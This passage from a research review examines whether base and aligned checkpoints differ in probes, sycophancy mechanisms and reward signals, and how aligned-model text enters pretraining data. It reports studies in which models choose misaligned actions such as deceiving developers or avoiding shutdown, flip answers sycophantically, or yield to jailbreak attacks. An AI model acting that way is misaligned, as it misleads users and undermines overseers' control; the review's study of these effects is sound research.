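The language model's values can't pass directly to the reward model, because a new reward head replaces the layer that produces token probabilities and doesn't have to reward high-probability words. By the first checkpoint, when the gap between the controlled models was at its widest, they had already seen 16,000 preference pairs. The labels must have led both models to reward some property that sorted agency and communion words differently in each. One candidate for that property is how natural a reply seems. Annotators usually prefer replies that fit the question, and the backbone's states may represent "Love"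 as a more fitting answer in Gemma and "Freedom" as a more fitting one in Llama. The link between reward and word frequency is consistent with this explanation, though neither study tested it.

A head on frozen states could pick up a leaning in the same way, and the labels could correct it only by changing how the head weights the features in those states. For the same pairs, the gap between heads on frozen Gemma and frozen Llama should therefore be at least as large as the one Christian and colleagues found. The large gap in Yang and colleagues' models also suggests this. More labels could still shrink the gap between Gemma and Llama if the states represent whether an answer is fitting separately from whether it is good, and if enough pairs distinguish the two.

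Qwen's gap did not shrink, and may have grown, even though training could change the backbone. Training a backbone can evidently preserve or strengthen a leaning as well as weaken it, so a reward head on a frozen backbone may not always inherit more of that leaning than one trained together with its backbone.

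## Comparing the base and aligned versions of one model

The most direct way to see what alignment training adds is to fit the same kind of probe, on the same labels, to the states of a base model and of the aligned model made from it. The two models share an architecture and a pretraining run, so this comparison can separate the effects of pretraining and alignment training, which comparing Gemma with Llama can't do. If the probe predicts the labels much better from the aligned model's states, alignment training either added the information or made it easier for a linear probe to read. If it predicts them equally well from the base model's states, pretraining had already supplied the information.

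Each checkpoint needs its own probe, since a probe can fail on a new checkpoint just because the same information now lies along a different direction. Kirin's small test used the same evaluator on three versions of Ouro.

In the two main comparisons of this kind, the labels record what the aligned model did, not what people preferred. These comparisons therefore help explain where a model's own behaviour comes from, but they provide only indirect evidence about heads that learn from annotators.

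### When a hint changes the answer

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of hint that should not affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The simplest was a user's remark that C is probably the answer, when it isn't. Going along with a user's mistaken view is called sycophancy. The other six were an irrelevant fact, an irrelevant argument, example questions with wrong answers, two kinds of examples with a misleading pattern, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant had already given the wrong answer.

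The researchers tested the base and aligned versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question with and without the hint. A pair of prompts counted as "flipped" if the model answered correctly without the hint but chose the hinted wrong answer with it, and as "resisted" if the model answered correctly both times.

For each kind of hint, they computed a direction by subtracting the average last-token state for the resisted prompts from the average for the flipped ones. A new prompt's score is how far its state lies along that direction. They tested the directions on held-out datasets using AUROC, the probability that a random flipped prompt scores higher than a random resisted one. The aligned models averaged between 0.69 and 0.82, where chance is 0.5. Subtracting the direction from the aligned models' states restored the correct answer on 7 to 20% of flipped pairs,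 compared with under 5% for a random direction.

Most of the base models flipped too rarely to supply examples, so Gupta and colleagues devised a base-probe protocol. They took the flipped and resisted labels from the aligned model, ran the base model on the same prompts, and computed a new direction from the base states. They then repeated the procedure on the prompts without the hint. This control matters because the aligned model may flip mainly on hard questions, and the base states could reveal how hard a question is. The difference between the two AUROCs is the signal specific to the hint.

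| Model | Flipped pairs, base | Flipped pairs, aligned | Flip rate, base | Flip rate, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 5,953 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | 5,222 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 5,626 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | 7,146 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | 3,677 | 54% | 24% |

The rates in the table are the number of flipped pairs divided by the total number of flipped and resisted pairs. Four of the five base models flipped only 0.2 to 3.9% as many pairs as their aligned versions. These ratios exaggerate the contrast because the base models also resisted on fewer pairs. For example, Mistral's base model had 1,437 flipped or resisted pairs, and its aligned version had 11,290. The contrast in rates is smaller but still large.

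In those four base models, the signal specific to the hint was between +0.01 and +0.09, and in Mistral it was indistinguishable from zero. Gupta and colleagues compare this with the aligned models' lead over a random direction, +0.20 to +0.31, and conclude that alignment training amplifies the signal three- to fivefold. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the control for question difficulty is subtracted only from the base figure. But the ratio is similar when both are measured against chance, with the base states scoring about 0.07 above it and the aligned states just under 0.25, averaged over six kinds of hint.

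The average conceals a large difference between kinds of hint:

| Hint | Aligned states | Base states | Base states, hint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant argument | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Fake earlier answer | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Examples with wrong answers | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Examples with a misleading pattern | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

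Only the user's suggestion tests sycophancy in the usual sense. For that hint, the base model's states already carry well over half of the signal found in the aligned model's states (0.20 above chance, compared with 0.33). They carry almost no signal for a fake earlier answer. The claim that these weaknesses come from alignment training is therefore much better supported for some hints than for sycophancy.

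The base and aligned directions are also nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families. That is still more overlap than two random directions would usually have in a space of more than 100,000 dimensions.

Qwen2.5 is the exception throughout. Its base model flipped more often than its aligned version, its hint-specific signal was slightly negative (−0.03, not significant), and its two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19. Its unusual pretraining data may explain this.

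OLMo 2's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which helps show when the change happened. Among questions the model could answer without the hint, the flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. The average AUROC was 0.755 at that point and 0.759 after the final stage. In this model, imitating example answers produced most of the change, and the later training on preferences and checkable rewards added little.

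### A mechanism that alignment training strengthened

The base-probe protocol can miss a base model's representation of the hint. Flipped and resisted prompts all contain the hint, and the probe has to predict when the aligned model will follow it. The probe could therefore score 0.5 even if the base model's states encoded the hint in every prompt.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for the attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that carry a user's opinion. Attention heads move information between tokens and are unrelated to reward heads. The researchers copied one attention head's output from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and measured how far the answer moved back towards the one given without the opinion. Some early attention heads carried the opinion, and later ones retrieved the answer.

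The base model already had both groups of heads. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest later heads were the same in the two checkpoints. The later heads had almost identical effects in both. The ten early heads that were strongest in the aligned model had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the aligned model, where 1 would mean restoring the original answer completely. This comparison overstates the increase because the heads were chosen for being strong in the aligned model. Across all the early heads, the fitted increase was about a third. Alignment training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had built.

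This analysis required questions on which base Llama itself switched to a stated wrong answer. Chen and colleagues found such questions, using plain-text prompts for the base model that stated the wrong answer as a fact. Gupta and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same prompts, including conversations with an assistant, so part of base Llama's apparent resistance may come from a format it had not learned to handle.

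### Predicting which tasks Gemma chooses

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier online report from the project that led to Gilg and colleagues' paper, made a similar comparison with Gemma-3-27B. It used the same method as the later paper, fitting probes to utility scores derived from the aligned model's choices, with 10,000 tasks and about 15 comparisons per task. The probes were applied to states from prompts that presented a single task and no choice.

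To check that the probes weren't just learning which topics the model liked, the researchers trained them on 11 topics and tested them on the twelfth. The correlation with the utilities was 0.82 for the aligned states, 0.63 for the base states and 0.35 for a small text encoder. A linear fit therefore accounts for about 67%, 40% and 12% of the variation (the squares of the correlations). The target for all three probes was the aligned Gemma's choices.

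The gap between aligned and base states was largest for harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, mathematics and coding. Developers focus alignment training on these areas, so one would expect this pattern if that training had changed how Gemma represents its options.

The base model's correlation of 0.63 is harder to interpret. A reader objected that the text encoder, with 22 million parameters, was too weak a baseline. When the researchers replaced it with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the correlation came close to the base model's, and the pattern across topics was similar. Base Gemma's states may therefore predict the choices mainly because they represent the content of the tasks well. They can represent that a task is a tidy mathematics problem, which the aligned model will probably choose, without representing whether the task is attractive.

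The probes also read the two checkpoints at different positions. In the aligned model, they read at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Base Gemma had not been trained on that marker, so there they read at the last token of the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that alignment training might simply teach a model to gather information at the marker. Gilg and colleagues later found that position matters even within the aligned model, where averaging over the task's tokens gave visibly worse predictions than reading at the boundary between turns.

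### Where in the text the two versions differ

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared states at different positions in six pairs of base and aligned models. The models read a German text and then answered whether a person or an AI had written it. In three families, the states at the text's tokens were nearly the same before and after alignment training, with a similarity of 0.97 or more, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The median similarity was only 0.65 to 0.85 at the position where the answer forms. In two smaller Gemma 3 models, the medians were 0.80 to 0.83 at the text's tokens and 0.20 to 0.31 where the answer forms. This measure is biased upwards in small samples, so the contrast between positions is more informative than the values near 1.

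Laubrock also swapped states between checkpoints to find out which positions mattered. The base version of Apertus told human from AI summaries with a sensitivity of 0.43, where 0 is chance. After supervised fine-tuning, the sensitivity was −0.04. Halfway up the network, giving the fine-tuned model the base model's states for the text left the sensitivity at −0.11, but giving it the base model's states for the question after the text raised the sensitivity to 0.41. In the lower layers, the text states carried part of the difference.

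Most reward heads take the hidden state at the last token of a reply as input. If the pattern in these prompts also holds for replies, that state is among those that alignment training has changed most, and a head that averaged over all the reply's tokens would probably depend more on pretraining. A fair comparison of checkpoints would report results at several token positions.

### Changing the persona and steering the choice

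If the Gemma probe only recognised tasks that the model usually likes, its predictions should fail when the model's preferences change. The earlier report tested this with system prompts (instructions given before the user's message) such as "You hate cheese". On tasks about the prompt's subject, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with changes in Gemma's choices. A finer test compared two ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which said the character liked something in one version and disliked it in the other. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe's score shifted more for the relevant task than for any of the other 49.

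The default assistant's probe did less well with whole characters. Its correlation with a character's choices was 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner and 0.73 for a devotee of beauty, but 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. A probe fitted to the villain predicted the sadist's choices with a correlation of 0.68, so the states contained the information, but the direction used by the default assistant's probe did not work for the sadist.

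Steering Gemma's states along the probe's direction also had a modest effect on its choices, shifting the probability of a choice by about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no firm preference.

The paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 revises these results. Steering at layer 23 gave the nearly complete control described at the start, whereas the earlier report used a direction from layer 31. Gilg and colleagues found the effect concentrated in layers 17 to 26, so the choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. With the same sadist character, now called "evil", the assistant's probe reached +0.24, even though the character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The paper also adopts the stronger text encoder as its baseline. The aligned model's probe still beats it, by a wider margin on unfamiliar topics.

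Other results in the paper limit its conclusions. Steering had almost no effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted that model's choices slightly better than Gemma's. When the researchers trained Qwen itself to be a sadist, instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's choices, while a probe fitted to the sadist's own states reached 0.71. In Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe partly carried over to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. Further training can leave a probe useful or make it useless, depending on the model and the training.

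The wording also became more cautious. In the conference abstract, Gilg and colleagues call the preference representation "largely shared across personas", but in the revised paper they claim only that some preference information transfers. Under the revised claim, anyone using a probe to measure a model's values needs to test the probe on each persona and each new checkpoint.

### Splitting the computation into two parts

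A comparison of checkpoints can also do without labels and probes. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measured how much of a model's computation on a given prompt comes from fine-tuning, which here covers all training after pretraining. Each layer of a language model adds a vector to the state it receives. The researchers passed the aligned model's state through the base model's version of the same layer as well, and split the result:

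aligned layer's output = base layer's output + difference

The base layer's output is the pretraining component and the difference is the fine-tuning component. They summed each component over all layers at the last token and calculated

TuCo = size of fine-tuning sum / (size of pretraining sum + size of fine-tuning sum)

where the size of a vector is the sum of its entries' absolute values. If the pretraining sum is (3, −1) and the fine-tuning sum is (0.5, 0.5), their sizes are 4 and 1, and TuCo is 0.2.

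The split is exact, but the component names can mislead. Both versions of each layer receive the aligned model's state, so from the second layer on, the "pretraining" component includes the base layer's response to changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. Changes in different layers can also cancel in the sum, so TuCo can be low even if fine-tuning changed a lot in individual layers.

As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared TuCo on excerpts of web text and conversations from HH-RLHF. It was higher for the conversations, and it separated the two with an AUROC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. Multiplying Llama 2 13B's fine-tuning component by 1.25 during inference raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The component therefore affects the opinions a model expresses, but scaling all of it at once can't show which part of the training was responsible.

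TuCo also fell under three kinds of attack meant to get round safety training: adding an optimised string of characters, translating a harmful request into a language with little training data, and filling the prompt with examples of harmful behaviour. Successful attacks tended to have lower values than failed ones. The AUROC for separating the two was 0.83 to 0.94 in four of six models, 0.66 in Vicuna 13B, and 0.51 in Llama 3 8B, where very few attacks succeeded. The contribution of fine-tuning evidently varies between prompts, and a single figure for a whole model would hide much of that variation.

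The direction of the fine-tuning component matters more to a reward head's score than its size. Suppose a linear head with weights w reads the final state before any normalisation. Its score is then the sum of w·(initial state), w·(pretraining sum) and w·(fine-tuning sum). In the example above, a head with weights (0, 2) gets −2 from the pretraining sum and +1 from the fine-tuning sum. A head with weights (1, −1) gets 4 and 0, so fine-tuning contributes nothing directly to its score, although TuCo is still 0.2. Nuti and colleagues did not study reward heads, but anyone with both checkpoints could use their decomposition to do this calculation.

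### What a base checkpoint cannot settle

A probe that works on base states shows that they contain the information, but the base model may not use it. Laubrock's second task was to judge whether statements were true, including some that contained "not". Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every base and aligned model, yet several base models answered poorly. Alignment training corrected their answers. When models were asked who had written a text, alignment training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still tell the texts apart. In both cases, probe accuracy alone would have suggested that alignment training changed almost nothing.

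The same gap exists in aligned models. Gilg and colleagues removed their preference direction from Gemma's states at every token in a given layer, and Gemma still made the same choice on 98 to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more choices. Researchers can control Gemma's choices by steering along the preference direction, but the direction evidently isn't necessary for Gemma to make them.

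How far alignment training moves a direction also depends on what the direction represents. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base and aligned models, while the direction for refusal differs and transfers poorly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether models represent that someone is testing them. In OLMo, the cosine between the base and aligned directions was 0.72 at one model size and 0.83 at another, far above the figures of Gupta and colleagues. The study also found that these probe scores had almost no correlation with whether the model mentioned being tested. A reward head that favours both honesty and refusals could therefore rely on pretraining for honesty and alignment training for refusals. A single comparison of overall accuracy would not separate the two.

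All these comparisons assume that the base checkpoint shows what a model was like before alignment, and Qwen2.5 is a reason to doubt that. If the pretraining text already contains replies from aligned models, subtracting the base result from the aligned one will attribute some of those models' preferences to pretraining.

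## Preference data and assistant text inside base models

A base model has had no separate stage of alignment training, but its pretraining data may still be contaminated with preference data or text from aligned models. Many developers now add such text on purpose.

An example using the implicit reward illustrates how much this can distort a comparison of base and aligned checkpoints. Suppose a request has two possible replies, a refusal and an answer, and the aligned model refuses 80% of the time. If the base model refused 2% of the time, the implicit reward (with b = 1) is 5.3 higher for the refusal than for the answer. If the base model had read many chatbot refusals and already refused 20% of the time, the difference is 2.8. The aligned model behaves identically in both cases, but in the second the comparison attributes about half as much of its preference for refusal to alignment training.

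### Four routes into the pretraining data

Preference data can enter a base model's training data most directly as a copy of a public preference set. A web crawler may collect a copy that someone has reposted on a website or in a code repository. HH-RLHF labels the two replies in each pair "chosen" and "rejected", so a model trained on a full copy could memorise which reply the worker picked. A reward head tested on those pairs might then do well partly because its backbone was trained on the labels.

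Text written by aligned models is probably far more common than preference data. People post chatbot replies online, and developers generate text in bulk. Such text rarely includes a rejected alternative, so the backbone learns only to predict the tone, layout and refusals that someone else's alignment training produced. One possible explanation for the difference between Gemma and Llama is that reward heads favour replies that the backbone represents as fitting. If so, this text would raise the scores of chatbot-like replies even where the annotators had no preference for them.

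Developers also use aligned models and reward models to select pretraining data. This filtering affects which human writing the backbone is trained on and how often, without adding any text. A filter that favours clear explanations might lead the backbone to represent clarity more strongly, and a penalised head gives more weight to strongly represented features.

Finally, the pretraining text includes news, research and fiction about AI systems. A backbone can learn from these how an AI typically behaves. What it learns could affect its states whenever a text presents the speaker as an AI assistant, which is common in the replies that reward heads score.

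### What developers put into base models

According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used its earlier aligned models, Qwen2-Instruct, to score pretraining documents for quality and sort them by subject. It then cut back on shopping, social media and entertainment pages and added more on technology and science. Alibaba also used two aligned models with 72 billion parameters to generate synthetic text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, then filtered this text with a general reward model and another for mathematics. Qwen2.5's base models were therefore trained partly on text that reward models had selected. The report's account of the pretraining data gives its total size, 18 trillion tokens, but not the synthetic share. This unusual pretraining data may explain why the base model readily follows misleading hints, though Gupta and colleagues note that their comparison can't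 test the idea.

The training data for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are public, so outsiders can see much more. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a small classifier that scores web pages for quality. Its examples of good text came from four collections. ELI5 consists of explanations that people wrote on Reddit, but the other three (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of output from OpenAI's models. Ai2 dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a page that resembled a ChatGPT answer could count several times as much in training as an ordinary one.

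Before releasing the base model, Ai2 also trained it on a further 100 billion tokens, a stage known as midtraining:

| Midtraining data | Share |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific documents | 32% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 14% |
| Code from public repositories | 10% |
| Synthetic code | 10% |
| Thinking traces | 8% |
| Instructions with answers | 6% |

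Thinking traces are the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. The ones in this mix came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini and others. The instruction data include 1.1 billion tokens of example conversations from *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier Ai2 project on alignment training. In a test on an intermediate version of the mix, leaving out the instructions and thinking traces lowered the base model's average benchmark score from 50.7 to 48.8.

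Ai2 removed the special markers that normally separate a user's turn from an assistant's, because models that saw them in midtraining kept outputting them. A base model can therefore have been trained on many conversations without outputting the markers that would make this obvious.

NVIDIA mixes similar data into its main pretraining. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) list general, scientific and programming examples in the style of fine-tuning data, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes such examples in a 20-trillion-token run. Some of Ultra's new data directly concern values. NVIDIA had earlier built multiple-choice questions about moral situations from two research collections of everyday norms and actions. For Ultra, it had an aligned Qwen3 model write out the reasoning for a sample of these questions. Training on this data teaches a base model to judge conduct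 using Qwen3's reasoning as an example.

Data of this kind also spreads between developers. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using an instruction-style dataset released by NVIDIA, which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists three parts of the same dataset. Each is repeated between three and six times, and together they make up 6.7% of the training tokens, or almost 1.6 trillion. A reward head on this model would read hidden states shaped in part by two Chinese companies' aligned models, even if the model had been chosen as a neutral European backbone.

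The largest totals come from rewriting existing text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them based on web pages. These totals probably overstate how much the models learned about preferences, because a rewritten page keeps much of its original content and much of the other synthetic text is mathematics and code. But developers chose the data mainly for its effect on tests of ability, which provide little evidence about any effect on values.

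### Pretraining on instructions alone

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained models only on instructions and answers. They collected requests that people had typed into chatbots, forums and search engines, removed the harmful ones, and turned the rest into about 18 million templates with blanks. They matched each web document with suitable templates. A small language model then filled in the blanks and extracted an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A judge model with 3.8 billion parameters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4, which left more than a billion instruction-answer pairs. Models trained on these pairs gave better replies on three benchmarks than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents.

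The judge's top score was for answers that addressed the request without extraneous, vague or repetitive content. Pretraining this way exposes a model only to answers that passed a test of relevance and concision. If a reward head on that model's states gave concise replies high scores, the pretraining data might be part of the reason, not just the annotators' labels. The data probably teach the model much less about when to refuse, because people wrote most of the words and the harmful requests were removed.

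*It's All Training* (2026) uses no base model. Its models have up to 13 billion parameters and are trained in a single stage on synthetic text derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For 20% of the questions in the main part of this text, the target response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The researchers introduced that preference at the start of training, so there is no finished checkpoint without it to use as a baseline.

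### Training on documents about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training a model on text about AI changes how it behaves as an AI. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first had ordinary data. The second had data from which a blocklist had removed documents about AI, about 9% of the total. The third and fourth had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted well in the third model's documents and badly in the fourth's.

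The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. One action was misaligned, such as deceiving the assistant's developers or avoiding shutdown. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the situations in 2,671 of the questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Situations with documents | Situations without documents |
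|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Aligned models wrote both sets of synthetic documents, so the difference between 51% and 9% must come mainly from the conduct the documents described rather than the writers' style. The 9% could partly reflect memorization, since there were about 2,800 documents for each question, but memorization can't explain the 6% on situations without documents.

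Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same alignment training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by direct preference optimization on 270,000 preference pairs. They tested the trained models with a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. Alignment training therefore did not erase the effect of about 5.5 billion tokens of pretraining text.

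The effect sometimes reversed. After alignment training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. Each condition had only one training run, and the safety preference pairs mostly concerned misuse by people rather than the risks tested. Alignment training aimed at those risks might have left a smaller difference.

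### Inserting values from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added first-person value judgments to ordinary documents. They gave an aligned Qwen3.5 model a constitution (a written set of principles) and had it comment on what it had read so far in each document. They inserted these reflections into 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the total. Half of the annotated text came from documents rated harmful and half from benign ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training data. A special assistant marker preceded each reflection.

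The larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another trained on them only in midtraining, and others never trained on them. All then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, with replies the Qwen model had written under the same constitution.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The model that saw reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model that first saw them in midtraining, and 18 points less often than the model without reflections. For smaller models, trained on 100 billion tokens, these gaps were only about 4 and 2 points. The larger model with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining version and the models without reflections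 ranked learning and creativity highest. Reflections in midtraining were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

The improvement on the dilemmas depended on the later training. When the researchers kept the requests in the example conversations but used the datasets' original replies, early reflections no longer gave a clear advantage. In another test, they removed every conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full training, while the model without reflections never cited them.

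A leaning from pretraining can therefore stay hidden until alignment training brings it out. Comparing the behaviour of the two checkpoints would then wrongly attribute the leaning to alignment training, which is the reverse of the error in the refusal example.

The two studies found different effects of timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI at the end of base training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. After alignment training, the models made misaligned choices 15.2% and 13.2% of the time, respectively. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added late did not improve choices in the dilemmas. One possible reason is that Tice and colleagues' documents described choices much like those in their test, whereas the reflections commented on unrelated web pages. A model may quickly learn what an AI does in a familiar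 situation but need much longer to acquire a general leaning.

Both studies measured the models' own choices, so applying their results to reward heads is an inference. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so someone could test this by training the same kind of reward head on all four, using the same labels.

### Looking for preference data in a base model

Researchers can search public training data for passages from a preference set. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds exact matches in all 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 32B. For Olmo 3's midtraining data, Ai2 used a faster method that checks short sequences of words at regular intervals and examines the surrounding text when one matches a benchmark. Ai2 found entire validation and test sets, many of them in existing instruction collections. But it searched only for the benchmarks it uses to evaluate its models,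 so this process would not have removed a preference set outside that list.

Nobody appears to have published how much of HH-RLHF, or of any reward benchmark, is in a pretraining corpus. The closest result is about reward model training data. Liu and colleagues found that requests from RewardBench overlapped with their Skywork set and two other public preference sets. When they removed the overlapping pairs they had identified and retrained, their reward models scored higher on the benchmark, perhaps because many of those pairs recorded preferences that differed from RewardBench's.

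Finding a dataset's text in the training data doesn't prove that the text affected the model. Ai2 found all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its data, but a model trained on the cleaned data did better on GSM8K. A search can also miss a real influence. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that removing exact copies of a test leaves paraphrases, discussions and text distilled from other models. This problem is greater for preferences, because a chatbot's reply can reflect its developer's preferences without sharing a phrase with any preference dataset.

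If a base model's training data are secret, one can test whether they included a particular dataset by showing the model a few items from it and letting the model continue. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) did this with four base models and 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. None of the benchmarks was a preference set, but the same method would work on HH-RLHF. Long verbatim passages would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but their absence would prove little, because models can learn from text that they can't reproduce.

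Membership tests are meant to establish whether a particular text was in the training data, often from the probabilities the model gives it. They tend to work poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons: a model usually trains on each text only once among a vast number of others, and texts outside the training data often closely resemble texts inside it. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that near-copies make it unclear what should count as being in the data. Stronger tests can beat guessing, as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) shows, but they take a great deal of computation at this scale.

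Testing whether a model was trained on HH-RLHF also requires similar pairs that were certainly not in its training data. These are hard to find, because pairs collected later will differ in topic and wording. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined six datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. In all six, a classifier using only which words each text contained could tell training texts from the others. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that without a proper sample of texts the model was not trained on, nobody can know how often a test raises false alarms. The publisher of a new preference set could provide such a sample by withholding a random half of the pairs.

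A simpler control is to use a model trained on older text. Anthropic released HH-RLHF in April 2022, so a model whose data end before then can't have been trained on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also expects little AI-generated text in DCLM-Pool, a large collection of web pages from before 2023. But an early cut-off date doesn't remove fiction and research about AI, which go back decades, or prevent the text from being filtered later. The quality filter for the DCLM training set was trained using OpenHermes-2.5, a set of mostly GPT-4 output from 2023, so an aligned model's style influenced which of the older pages were kept. Tice and colleagues used DCLM as the web text for their models, so even their model trained on ordinary data is not a fully neutral baseline.

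## Training a model on a reward read from itself

Training a model on a reward read from itself can reinforce its existing leanings. The effect is easiest to calculate when there are no annotators and the reward comes entirely from the model's own probabilities.

### A reward with no human labels

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, derive such a score, which they call the endogenous reward, and argue that every model trained to predict the next token already contains one. They treat writing as a series of decisions. The text so far is the state s, and the next token t is the action. At each step the model computes a number for every possible token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

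p(t | s) = exp(Q(s, t) / a) / sum over all tokens u of exp(Q(s, u) / a)

Here Q(s, t) is the logit and a is the temperature, usually 1. In reinforcement learning, the same formula describes an agent that maximises its total reward plus a bonus of a times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Q(s, t) is then the best total the agent can expect if it picks t now. Li and colleagues interpret the logits as these totals and work out which reward would produce them.

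The total for t is the immediate reward for t plus the value V of the longer text s′ that results. Subtracting that value, which is known as the inverse Bellman step, leaves the reward:

r(s, t) = Q(s, t) − V(s′), where V(s) = a × log(sum over all tokens u of exp(Q(s, u) / a))

Taking logarithms in the probability formula gives Q(s, t) = a × log p(t | s) + V(s), so

r(s, t) = a × log p(t | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

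In the sum over a whole reply, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel. The value after the last token is zero, which leaves

reward of a reply = a × log p(reply | request) + V(request)

The last term is the same for every reply to a request, so the endogenous reward ranks replies by how likely the model is to write them. If the model writes reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40%, A's reward is higher by a × log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405a.

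### Agreement with preference labels

Li and colleagues tested the score on RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs for evaluating reward models. The score matched 70.2% of the labels, and the best trained reward model in the comparison matched 70.1%.

| Reward | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
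| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |

The endogenous reward scores much higher on chat and lower on everything else. The published average equals the mean of the four subjects for the trained models, but not for the endogenous reward, whose mean would be 71.5%. The averages may therefore not be strictly comparable, though the two rewards are clearly close.

The result doesn't show that pretraining alone supplies a good reward, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also went through alignment training. If that training made the model likely to refuse dangerous requests, its probabilities will favour refusals, and the safety score will reflect that training. Separating the effects of pretraining and alignment training would require a test on the base model, but Qwen2.5's base model was trained on text that reward models selected.

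The tested score also differs from the derived one. Li and colleagues gave the first token's reward a weight of 1 and multiplied the weight by 0.93 for each further token, down to a minimum of 0.03. With these weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel, and the first ten tokens of a 300-token reply carry about a third of the total weight. This may have helped on safety, because refusals are often recognisable from their opening words.

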